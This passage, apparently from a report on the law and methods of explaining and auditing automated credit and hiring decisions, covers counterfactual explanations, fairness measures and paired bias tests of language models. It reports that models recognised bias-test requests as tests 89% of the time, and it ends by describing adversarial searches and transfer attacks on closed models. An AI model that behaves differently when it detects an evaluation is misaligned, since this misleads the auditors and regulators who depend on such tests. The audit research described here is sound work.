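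The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. This is a fairly direct demand for faithfulness, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it doesn't tell the applicant whether she has lived at her address for too short a time or how much longer she would need to stay.

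The commentary was clearly written with scorecards in mind. It lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons, and one method it accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. This works when the score is a sum of points. When inputs interact, no factor has its own points, so the lender has to construct a substitute, typically with a feature attribution. The notice may then give debt as a principal reason even if paying off some of it would not improve the applicant's score.

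*Task 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is clearer about the limits of such approximations. It tells organisations that tools for explaining a black box will not give them a full picture of it, and that they should make this clear to the staff who use the model and the people it affects. The guidance recommends including counterfactual tools. It also advises organisations to prefer interpretable models and avoid black boxes when they process social or demographic data, where discrimination is a particular danger. Organisations should also record each update to the model, which would help someone who was refused find out which version was used.

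This guidance for organisations does not itself give anyone a new right. It calls for a "close approximation" of the model's logic but does not specify how close it must be.

### What regulators can demand

Regulators can get much more than applicants can. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority obtain all the personal data and information it needs for its tasks. This could include the model's outputs for test cases the authority chooses. Its staff have a duty of secrecy, which weakens the argument that disclosure would reveal trade secrets.

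Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights a separate way to obtain documentation that the Act requires companies to keep. They obtain it through the national authority that supervises AI systems. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the system has broken the law, they can ask that authority to organise technical tests. This power is limited for now because the duty to produce most of the documentation for high-risk systems has been postponed. The national authorities are also behind schedule. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only a handful of member states had notified the European Commission of their official contact points.

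A regulator that wants to compare approval rates between ethnic groups may find that the lender has no data on ethnicity. The European Union now allows organisations that use AI systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect bias, but does not require them to look for bias.

The European Commission regulates general-purpose models, such as large language models, under the EU's AI Act. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate such a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface, which lets it query the model, or through other technical means, including source code. The Act does not mention activations,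 although "other technical means" might well cover them.

The Commission's AI Office also supervises many products built on these models when the same company or group developed both. The office can request information, inspect premises and impose fines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its exclusive power doesn't cover systems used by police, border authorities and regulated financial institutions, so national authorities would normally still supervise a bank's credit model. A company risks a fine if it gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but the office has to discover the error first.

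A community group has no comparable right to question a model that has not made a decision about its members. The group can complain to the national authority under Article 85 of the AI Act if it has grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Otherwise it has to run its own audit with whatever access it can get.

These laws require in general terms that answers be truthful, but none sets a test or margin of error for how closely an explanation must match the model.

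| Who asks | Legal basis | What they must receive | What the law leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person subject to a fully automated decision in the EU | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data | How faithful the account must be, how she can check it, and which possible changes the company must mention |
| Person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system | AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | How faithful the explanation must be, whether it must cover the model's workings, and whether the right applies before 2 December 2027 |
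| Applicant refused credit in the United States | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons, accurately described | How to extract accurate reasons from a model whose inputs interact |
| Person affected by an AI decision in the UK | ICO guidance, which creates no new right | An understandable account, with a warning about its limits if the model is a black box | How close the approximation must be |
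| EU data protection authority | GDPR, Article 58 | All personal data and information necessary for its tasks | How thoroughly it must test a company's explanation |
| Equality or other fundamental-rights body in the EU | AI Act, Article 77 | Documentation, and technical tests if the documents are insufficient | What the tests must measure |
| European Commission | AI Act, Article 92 | Access to a general-purpose model for evaluation | Whether access extends to activations, and how faithful the developer's own account of the model must be |

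## Asking what would have changed one person's decision

A refused loan applicant usually wants to know what would have got her approved. A lender can find out by rerunning its model on altered versions of her data, and the EU's highest court has suggested that this kind of answer may satisfy the GDPR. But many changes could have led to approval, so someone has to choose which ones to tell her about.

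Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. In their example, a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have been approved on £45,000. They intended these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before applying again. An explanation that helps with one of these can be useless for another.

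### Searching for the nearest approved input

Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

0.1 × income + 0.5 × balance − 5

is at least 0, with income and account balance both in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 30 and a balance of 2 scores 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, so the lender refuses her. Raising her income to 40 would bring the score to exactly 0, and so would raising her balance to 4.

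With two inputs and a known formula, anyone can work this out on paper. For other models, Wachter and colleagues let a computer search for the answer. As Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, restate the method, the computer looks for the altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(f(x′) − y′)² + λ × d(x, x′)

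Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants, which in this example is 0. The squared term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows as the gap between them widens. The distance d(x, x′) measures how much the data have changed. The positive number λ sets how heavily the search penalises distance compared with missing the target.

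If λ is too large, the search returns a change too small to reverse the decision. Suppose that raising income by 10 counts as a distance of 1 and that changing the balance instead would add more distance. With λ = 1, the sum is smallest at an income of 35, where the lender would still refuse her. With λ = 0.01, it is smallest at 39.95, which is only slightly too low. The developer therefore has to keep λ small and run the final answer through the model to check that the decision changes. Another version of the method avoids λ by considering only inputs that the model approves and choosing the one with the smallest distance.

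The formula uses only the model's outputs, so being able to query the model is enough. Wachter and colleagues' program, however, followed the rate at which the model's output changes as its inputs change, which is easiest to obtain with access to the model's internals. For collections of decision trees, whose outputs change in steps rather than smoothly, developers commonly use programs that alter many trial inputs at random, keep the most promising, and alter those again.

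The applicant doesn't need to see inside the model either. In one demonstration, Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades. Its 941 weights would mean nothing to most people, but the explanation for one student was that he or she would have had an average prediction with an entrance exam score of 34.

### How the distance picks the answer

A $10,000 rise in income and a $2,000 rise in balance are hard to compare directly. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's typical spread and add up the results:

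d(x, x′) = |change in income| ÷ spread of incomes + |change in balance| ÷ spread of balances

The measure of spread is the *median absolute deviation*. To calculate it, the developer finds the median of an input over a group of people, works out how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. For incomes of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90, the median is 30, the distances are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 60, and the spread is 10. It would still be 10 if the richest person earned 900, so a few extreme cases have little influence.

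The refused applicant's two options then compare as follows.

| Change | Distance if the spreads are 10 (income) and 1 (balance) | Distance if the spreads are 10 (income) and 4 (balance) |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Balance from 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The lender tells her to earn more if balances typically vary by 1, but to save more if they vary by 4, even though the model and her details are the same. The developer's choice of distance therefore determines which explanation she gets. The spread used in that distance depends on whose balances the developer measured, perhaps those of all the bank's customers or only those of recent applicants, and either choice is easy to defend.

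The nearest approved input also depends on how the changes are added up. If the developer squares each change before adding, with spreads of 10 and 4, the nearest approved input has an income of 32 and a balance of 3.6. Squaring favours several small changes over a single large one. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it tends to leave most values unchanged, which makes the advice easier to follow.

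The way distance is measured affects which change counts as the smallest. One example is a law-school network that uses race, earlier grades and the entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Using squared differences without adjusting for spread, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was to a grade average of 8.4, roughly double the maximum on the usual American scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Using the median-based distance, it was to an exam score of 34.9, with no change in grades.

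A poor or self-serving choice between two sensible answers is hard to spot, unlike nonsense such as a grade average of 8.4. A developer can penalize changes to one input so heavily that the input never appears in any explanation, which would be a simple way to produce the flattering examples that Langenbucher and Bauer worry about. An applicant's best protection is to ask for several answers. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving a varied set, which they obtain by starting the search from different random points. The applicant in the example would then hear about both her income and her balance and could pick the easier change.

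### When doing better than the advice fails

Suppose the lender's model also refuses everyone with an income from 41 to 43, whatever their balance, perhaps because it learned from several past borrowers in that range who happened to default. The advice that the applicant raise her income to 40 is still correct, but if she finds a job that pays 42 and applies again, the lender will refuse her again.

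Even with ordinary models, doing more than a counterfactual recommends can make the prediction unfavourable again. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, trained a standard collection of 20 decision trees on California census data to predict whether people have a high income. In the case they plot, this happens when the person works more hours than recommended.

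They illustrate what people take for granted with a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She decides to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan rests on two assumptions, and Günther and colleagues think she may well make a third:

- *Monotonicity*: a balance above $14,000 would also work, as would a higher income.
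- *Stability of the counterfactual*: the advice still holds if other facts change in the meantime, such as her age.
- *Stability around the input*: people similar to her would succeed by making the same change.

The bank's explanation covers only one case, a 32-year-old earning exactly $50,000 with exactly $14,000 in the bank, so it doesn't guarantee any of this.

Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the model also approves everyone in some box around it, where a box is a range for each input that extends at least slightly to both sides of the recommended value. When inputs vary continuously, the nearest counterfactual is never stable, because any such box would include an approved point closer to the applicant. In the earlier example, with a balance of 2, an income of $39,999 isn't enough.

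They also prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability does not narrow down how the model treats other people. This holds even if the applicant knows she can safely exceed the recommended value of one input while the others stay exactly as they are. The proof assumes that the model could be any continuous function with outputs between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply to a lender known to use a simple weighted sum.

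A lender can give safer advice by recommending a point further inside the approved region. With the pocket in place, it could tell the applicant to aim for an income of 45. She would then get the loan with any income above 44 and any balance above 1.2, so a slightly lower salary or an unexpected bill wouldn't ruin her plan. However, she would have to earn $5,000 more than the minimum.

### Explanation cards

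Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides the explanation should also state which conclusions the reader can draw from it. They call the result an *explanation card*. One of their examples, based on old German credit data, concerns an applicant with no savings. The card advises opening a savings account and putting 100 Deutschmarks in it, and then adds:

- The advice works for any savings above 100 marks, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
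- Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other facts, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may lead to another refusal.
- The model refuses similar applicants under 26.5 years old for the same reason, and the same change would help them.

Few applicants would guess that opening a checking account could undo the benefit of saving. A second card, for income predictions, recommends a master's degree and 32 hours of work a week. Its guarantee covers longer hours but not education beyond a master's degree, so someone who went on to a doctorate could no longer rely on it. For the lender whose model has a pocket of rejected incomes, a card would need a warning that an income of 40 is enough but one from 41 to 43 is not.

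The guarantees on these cards are exact because each model is a single decision tree. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether savings exceed 100 marks, and everyone with the same results reaches the same leaf and gets the same decision. Software follows the path to the approved leaf and collects the limits along the way. These limits form a box, and the model approves every input inside it, including combinations nobody has tried. To find similar applicants, the software takes the refused people in the box around the applicant and keeps those whom the recommended change would move into the approved box.

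This is the easy case. Günther and colleagues use their collection of 20 trees mainly to illustrate the problem, and they don't produce a counterfactual card for it. A lender with a more complex model would need another way to establish the box. That box might be too small to be useful, but a card would at least show its size.

The applicant also has to trust the lender's calculation. A regulator who can query the model can check the calculation by running the model on random inputs from the ranges stated on the card. A single refusal shows that the card is wrong. If the model approves all 300 of 300 inputs, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it refuses less than 1% of inputs in those ranges, though it could still refuse a small group of them.

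Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could give deployers cards, which deployers could use to prepare explanations under Article 86 of the AI Act. They haven't yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, but they cite earlier work in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when given as ranges.

### From a counterfactual to recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the data with everything else held constant. Recourse is a change the applicant can actually make, while other things in her life usually change too.

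If she gets a better-paid job, she will probably save some of the extra money. Suppose each additional $1,000 of income adds $200 to her balance. She then needs an income of only 35, because her balance will be 3 and her score will be 3.5 + 1.5 − 5 = 0. The advice to reach 40 would require twice the raise she needs. But if the new job pays 40 and she has to spend $1,500 on a car for it, her balance will be 0.5 and her score will be −0.75, so the lender will refuse her even though she followed its advice.

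Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignores such links. They argued that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain, and that people can use counterfactuals without them. One use is finding mistakes. If the lender tells an applicant that she would have been approved on an income of 40, and she already earns 40, the lender has the wrong figure. Changing one input at a time makes sense here, because a typing error in the income field doesn't alter the balance. Causal links matter a great deal for advice about the future. Artelt and colleagues note that these links are often unknown, so someone has to estimate them from data or get them from experts.

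A counterfactual can include changes that the person can't make. For two Black students in the law-school data, the smallest change that would have produced an average prediction was a higher exam score combined with being white. This shows that the network's prediction depended on their race, which gives them grounds to contest it. A lender that leaves unchangeable inputs out of its answers to make them practical would also remove this evidence. An applicant who wants to challenge a decision should therefore ask for counterfactuals that include race, age and similar facts, while one who wants a loan should ask for changes she can make, though there may not be any.

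The model may also change before she returns. Suppose the lender raises the constant in its formula from 5 to 5.5 while she is working towards an income of 40. She then scores 4 + 1 − 5.5 = −0.5 and is refused. Artelt and colleagues describe a stricter search that guards against this. The developer lists plausible changes to the model, and the computer looks for the nearest input that every version would approve. If the constant could be anything from 5 to 5.5, the answer is an income of 45. But nobody can list every future change, and the lender doesn't have to honour a counterfactual. The applicant would be better protected if the lender promised to honour its advice for a fixed period.

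### Finding the nearest answer can be hard

Anyone who can query the model can use a single query to check whether a counterfactual is true. Checking whether it is the nearest one is much harder, as Artelt and colleagues show by collecting earlier results and adding their own.

These results use the term *NP-hard*. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve fast. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, an assumption known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

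Finding the nearest counterfactual is fast for a single decision tree, a weighted sum with a cut-off, and models in which raising an input can only push the decision one way. It is NP-hard for ordinary neural networks and for collections of decision trees, which are often used on tables of data.

Even approximate answers can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a value of Wachter's sum within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This holds for neural networks with just one layer of neurons between input and output, for collections of decision trees, and for models that copy the decisions of the most similar past cases.

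The exponential factor is less bad for applicants than it sounds. It can be so large because the sum includes the penalty for missing the requested output as well as the size of the change. With 300 yes/no inputs, a change that works can alter at most 300 times as many inputs as necessary. For the size of the change alone, Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result on neural networks, which says roughly that any fast method will sometimes recommend a change larger than necessary by a factor of the natural logarithm of the number of neurons. That factor is about seven for a network with 1,000 neurons.

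The new theorems, like most of the earlier results, cover only yes/no inputs, so little is known about how hard the problem is for amounts such as income and debt. They also concern only the worst case, so a fast method might still find the nearest answer for nearly every real applicant while failing on a few specially constructed models.

Applicants mostly want short answers, which are easier to find. With 300 yes/no inputs, there are about 4.5 million ways to change up to three of them. If the model takes a millisecond per case, a lender can try them all in 75 minutes and be certain of missing none. Changing exactly ten inputs gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which is far too many to try, but few people could follow advice to change ten things at once. So a lender can't reasonably use the theorems as an excuse for not looking for short answers.

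Artelt and colleagues recommend that developers usually settle for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one. Some uses may require the exact answer, and the deployer may then have to avoid certain types of model. An applicant could therefore be told, correctly, that $10,000 more would have changed the decision, even though $6,000 more would have been enough.

### Promises that no method can keep together

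Even with unlimited computing power, no method can give everyone the kind of advice they might expect. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) list nine properties people might want from an explanation method and prove that no method can achieve any of seven combinations of them for every model and every person. A method may still achieve one of these combinations for a particular, well-behaved model. The proofs assume that each input has a finite number of possible values, so a lender would have to round incomes or put them in bands.

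One impossible combination consists of three reasonable promises:

1. Everyone gets an answer.
2. The answer names only values that the person doesn't already have.
3. Anyone with those values gets a different decision, whatever the rest of their data.

The promises conflict if, for example, a lender's model approves applicants with either a guarantor or a mortgage but refuses those with both or neither. Suppose an applicant has neither. Getting a guarantor would get her approved, but it would get someone who already has a mortgage refused, so that answer breaks the third promise. Getting a mortgage fails in the same way, and getting both would leave her refused. The lender has to break a promise or give her no answer.

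Another combination of requirements can be impossible to meet when a lender wants to send every refused applicant the same letter. The letter must recommend at least one value, and it must recommend only values the recipient lacks. If every possible value is already held by some refused applicant, no letter can meet both requirements.

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including those that minimise a distance, do not meet the third promise. They guarantee only that the change works for this person if the rest of her data stays the same. Better search software would not remove this limitation, which is a good reason to state the conditions on a card.

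They suggest that people might prefer a different kind of explanation, which names facts in the person's data that would change the decision if they had any other value. These explanations are short when they exist, but they would rarely exist for a refusal based on amounts of money, because the other values include lower incomes, which would get hardly anyone approved.

### What people learn from counterfactuals

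Researchers have developed many counterfactual methods without checking whether they help people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on the subject, only 21% of which included any user tests.

Their own experiment tested 127 participants using a fictional app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts: units drunk, weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer with some text. One group saw counterfactuals, for example that John, who drank 4 units, would have been under the limit after only 3. Another saw causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group learned only that he was over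 the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's answers for 40 more people without feedback or explanation, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (summed ratings) | Trust (summed ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

In this experiment, counterfactuals produced clearly higher satisfaction and trust than causal explanations, but no significant gain in accuracy. Compared with no explanation, they significantly improved accuracy, while the differences in satisfaction and trust could have been due to chance. So the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals create unjustified confidence. But the gain in accuracy over no explanation was only 4.6 percentage points, on a task where guessing would get about half the answers right.

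Whichever text they had seen, participants became better between the two rounds at judging cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not those that depended on units, weight or duration. Credit decisions depend heavily on amounts, so applicants may find explanations about income and debt relatively hard to learn from.

Other studies give less encouraging results. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study of a simulated app for choosing insulin doses. People who saw rules explaining why the app recommended one dose and not another felt they understood it better than people who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its recommendations, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) tested counterfactuals with an image classifier and found that people who saw them did not predict its output significantly better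 than people who saw no explanation. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyzed ratings from 206 people, who scored counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. The strongest predictors of satisfaction were feasibility, meaning that a person could make the suggested changes, and trust, meaning the belief that the changes would produce the desired outcome. That belief can be mistaken. An applicant told to raise her income to 40 might rate the advice highly for both qualities because she can't know that the model refuses people who earn 42.

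## Testing how a model treats groups of people

To find out whether the lender refuses Black applicants too often, a regulator has to run the model on many people and compare the results, rather than rely on one applicant's counterfactual. Deciding what to compare is the hard part, because "is the model fair?" covers several questions, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### One model, four answers

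Suppose a short-term lender uses a model to predict who will miss a payment, and refuses everyone the model flags. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 500 would miss a payment, so the group's *base rate* is 50%. In group B, 200 would, so its base rate is 20%. The model flags 500 people in group A, 400 of whom would miss a payment, and 200 people in group B, 160 of whom would.

| Question | Measure | Group A | Group B |
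|---|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the lender refuse? | Statistical parity, or demographic parity | 50% | 20% |
| Of the people it refuses, what share would have missed a payment? | Predictive parity | 80% | 80% |
| Of the people who would have missed a payment, what share does it refuse? | Equal true-positive rates | 80% | 80% |
| Of the people who would have paid on time, what share does it refuse? | Equal false-positive rates | 20% | 5% |

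The lender can correctly cite the second and third rows as evidence that its model works equally well for both groups. A reliable payer in group A can also correctly reply that she is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as a reliable payer in group B.

The lender can't fix the last row without changing one of the two above it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects them:

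false-positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true-positive rate

*Precision* is the share of flagged people who would have missed a payment. The equation gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. So if two groups have equal precision and true-positive rates but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ too. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that the only exception is a model that makes no mistakes.

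Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were correct. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool that met Northpointe's standard was bound to have unequal error rates.

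Base rates can themselves be misleading. If police arrest Black people more readily than others for the same conduct, arrest records will overstate the base rate for Black defendants. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its ordinary records are enough for only the first row of the table. For the other three, an auditor needs outcomes from another source, such as loans the lender made before it adopted the model.

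### Choosing a measure is an ethical decision

Mathematicians can prove that the measures conflict, but not which of them matters most, because that depends on who should bear the harm from the model's mistakes. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. It also notes that in criminal justice the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups. Anyone who insists on equal false-positive rates for Black and white defendants therefore has to decide whether to insist on them for men and women as well.

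People can make such choices without knowing machine learning, once someone has explained the options. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess a credit model. Each person chose which facts about applicants the model should not discriminate on, a fairness measure for each fact, and how big a gap to tolerate. Experts who work with the same German credit data often consider only age, gender and whether someone is a foreign worker. The participants chose six facts on average, and 15 of the 26 participants included whether the applicant had given a telephone number. Most used different measures for different facts.

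They made 128 choices of measure and picked *counterfactual fairness* most often, 31 times. It requires the decision to stay the same when only one attribute changes. Nobody chose equal approval rates, although experts use that measure widely. A sample of 26 can't establish what the public wants, but a regulator who compares only approval rates may be using a measure that few of the people affected would choose.

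### Running the test

An audit of how a model treats groups has six steps.

1. Choose the harm to look for, for example that Black applicants get fewer loans.
2. Choose the measure, and the size of gap that would matter, before seeing any results.
3. Draw a random sample of real applicants from each group, or construct cases that differ in a single attribute.
4. Run the model on every case. A language model may need several runs per case, because its answers can vary.
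5. Calculate the gap and its margin of error.
6. Report both, along with the source of the cases, the number of comparisons, the version of the model and the date.

Suppose the regulator draws 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants at random, and the model approves 60% of the first sample and 52% of the second. The gap is 8 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.043

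or 4.3 points, so the gap among all applicants is probably between 3.7 and 12.3 points. With only 100 people in each sample the margin would be 13.7 points, and the same 8-point gap could easily be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or weights, so a regulator needs no more cases to test a huge neural network than to test a scorecard with six entries.

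A real gap can still fall within customary limits. Luo and colleagues describe two limits that experts often use. The lower approval rate should be at least 80% of the higher one, or the difference between them should be no more than 10 percentage points. Here the ratio is 87% and the difference is 8 points, so the lender meets both limits, although the true difference could be above 10 points.

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. If the lender picks the cases, or the regulator has to guess applicants' ethnicity because nobody recorded it, the result could be wrong by much more than 4.3 points, and the regulator could not tell this from the formula.

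### Changing one attribute

The model might produce an 8-point gap without responding to race itself, for instance if the Black applicants in the sample have more debt on average. A *paired test* removes such differences by submitting the same application twice with only one attribute changed. The method comes from experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious résumés that were alike except for the name. In one experiment covering 108 of the largest American companies, applicants with distinctively white names got callbacks 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

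In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated this test with 14 language models as the employer. They took 6,006 real job advertisements and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model decided whether to invite each candidate to a telephone interview.

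| Model and release year | Yes to the white-named candidate only | Yes to the Black-named candidate only | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 in favour of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | 0.61 in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14, within the margin of error |

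Only pairs with two different answers affect the gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gap is 953 − 443 = 510 pairs, or 2.12% of 24,024. None of the 13 later models clearly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that newer training methods caused it. They didn't test that explanation, and the older generation includes only one model.

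Pairing makes a test much more sensitive. GPT-4o-mini's answer was yes for about half the candidates, so two separate random samples of 24,024 people each would have had a margin of error of about 0.9 points, and the model's 0.61-point gap would have been indistinguishable from chance. With pairs, the margin was under 0.3 points.

GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total. These differences nearly cancelled out between the races, so the model treated the two groups almost alike on average, but in those pairs it failed the measure that Luo's participants chose most often. Some of the differences may be random. Gao and colleagues used the models' least random setting, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that this doesn't make the models fully repeatable. An auditor can measure the random part by submitting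 the same applications twice and counting how often the answers differ.

### When other inputs stand in for race

A model can pass a paired test and still produce a large gap between groups. Suppose the lender's model doesn't use race but approves only 24% of applicants from one district, compared with 64% from everywhere else. If 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants live in that district, the model approves 60% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants. Changing the applicant's race in the file would change no decisions, because the gap comes from the model's use of district, which is correlated with race.

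Free text offers many more stand-ins for group membership. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 résumés without names and with identical language skills. The résumés differed only in a closing section on community work and interests, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds or, in the control version, at none. Nine language models had to identify the background, with "cannot determine" as an option. The models were right 76% of the time overall and every time when the hints were explicit. With subtle hints, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69%. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found similar clues in German résumés that language models had generated. Even after gendered wording was removed, the neutral term *Fachkraft* (specialist) was consistently associated with women's résumés. Ethnicity was much harder to recover.

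A model that can identify someone's background may not act on it. When Chen and Xiao had the models score the résumés for a job, the effect of ethnic background that the minority groups had in common was less than 0.13 points out of 100. But names are a weak signal, and a test that changes only the name can miss discrimination triggered by something else. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone.

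An auditor could catch more by changing the name, district and school together, but somebody must first decide which differences between applicants count as part of their race and which are legitimate grounds for a decision. A lender might defend using the district by pointing to falling house prices there. Whether that justifies refusing people is again an ethical question.

### Biases that the test creates

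Sometimes the design of a test creates apparent bias. Chen and Xiao also showed the models two résumés at a time and asked which was better. When the models had to pick one, candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to be selected at 39% of the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the customary 80% threshold. But the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When they were allowed to declare ties, seven of the nine models did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

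Vohra and Ravikiran ran a broader check of this kind, sending 40,726 requests to five recent models. The requests concerned hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated applicants one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of any demographic group, although the margins of error overlap.

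Their result is compatible with Gao's, because the two studies tested mostly different models and the gap was about one point or less in 11 of Gao's 13 later models. Together, the studies suggest that recent models respond only slightly to names in simple screening tasks like these, though Llama-3.1-8B is an exception.

A result of "no difference" is weak evidence unless the test could have detected a difference. To check whether their method could, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known biases in the triage rankings and measured them. They measured a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller bias included zero, so their test could have missed small biases.

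They also caught a mistake of their own. In one part of the study, the Black and white names had appeared on different applications, some stronger than others. This made it seem that rewording the instructions had led the models to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower than white applicants. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Another difficulty is that language models can often recognize a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models afterwards what a request had been for, the models described side-by-side comparisons of nearly identical applications as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also ranked all such applicants equally, even when the only difference was a hobby. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings only by mixing applications of different quality, and the models then described 2% of the requests as fairness tests.

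### Rare failures and small groups

Random samples work well for measuring common problems but poorly for finding rare ones. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 random applications through a model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. A lender that decides a million applications a year could still be making nearly 1,000 of these errors. More random queries would lower the 1-in-1,000 limit, but not to zero.

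The failures might also all affect one small group. Ten yes/no attributes, such as being over 60 or having a disability, divide applicants into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups. A sample of 3,000 contains about three people from each. Measuring every subgroup as precisely as in the lending example would take more than a million cases. If the auditor tested all 1,024 subgroups at the usual 5% level, about 50 would appear to face discrimination by chance.

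Rare harms call for a directed search, in which the auditor starts with cases that seem likely to go wrong and keeps altering them to bring the model closer to failure. Anyone who can query the model can do this. According to Casper and colleagues, access to the model's internals makes such searches much more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which changes to the input move the output most quickly toward failure. Auditors without that access can develop an attack on an openly available model and then try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that this method produced several of the most effective attacks on leading language models of the time.

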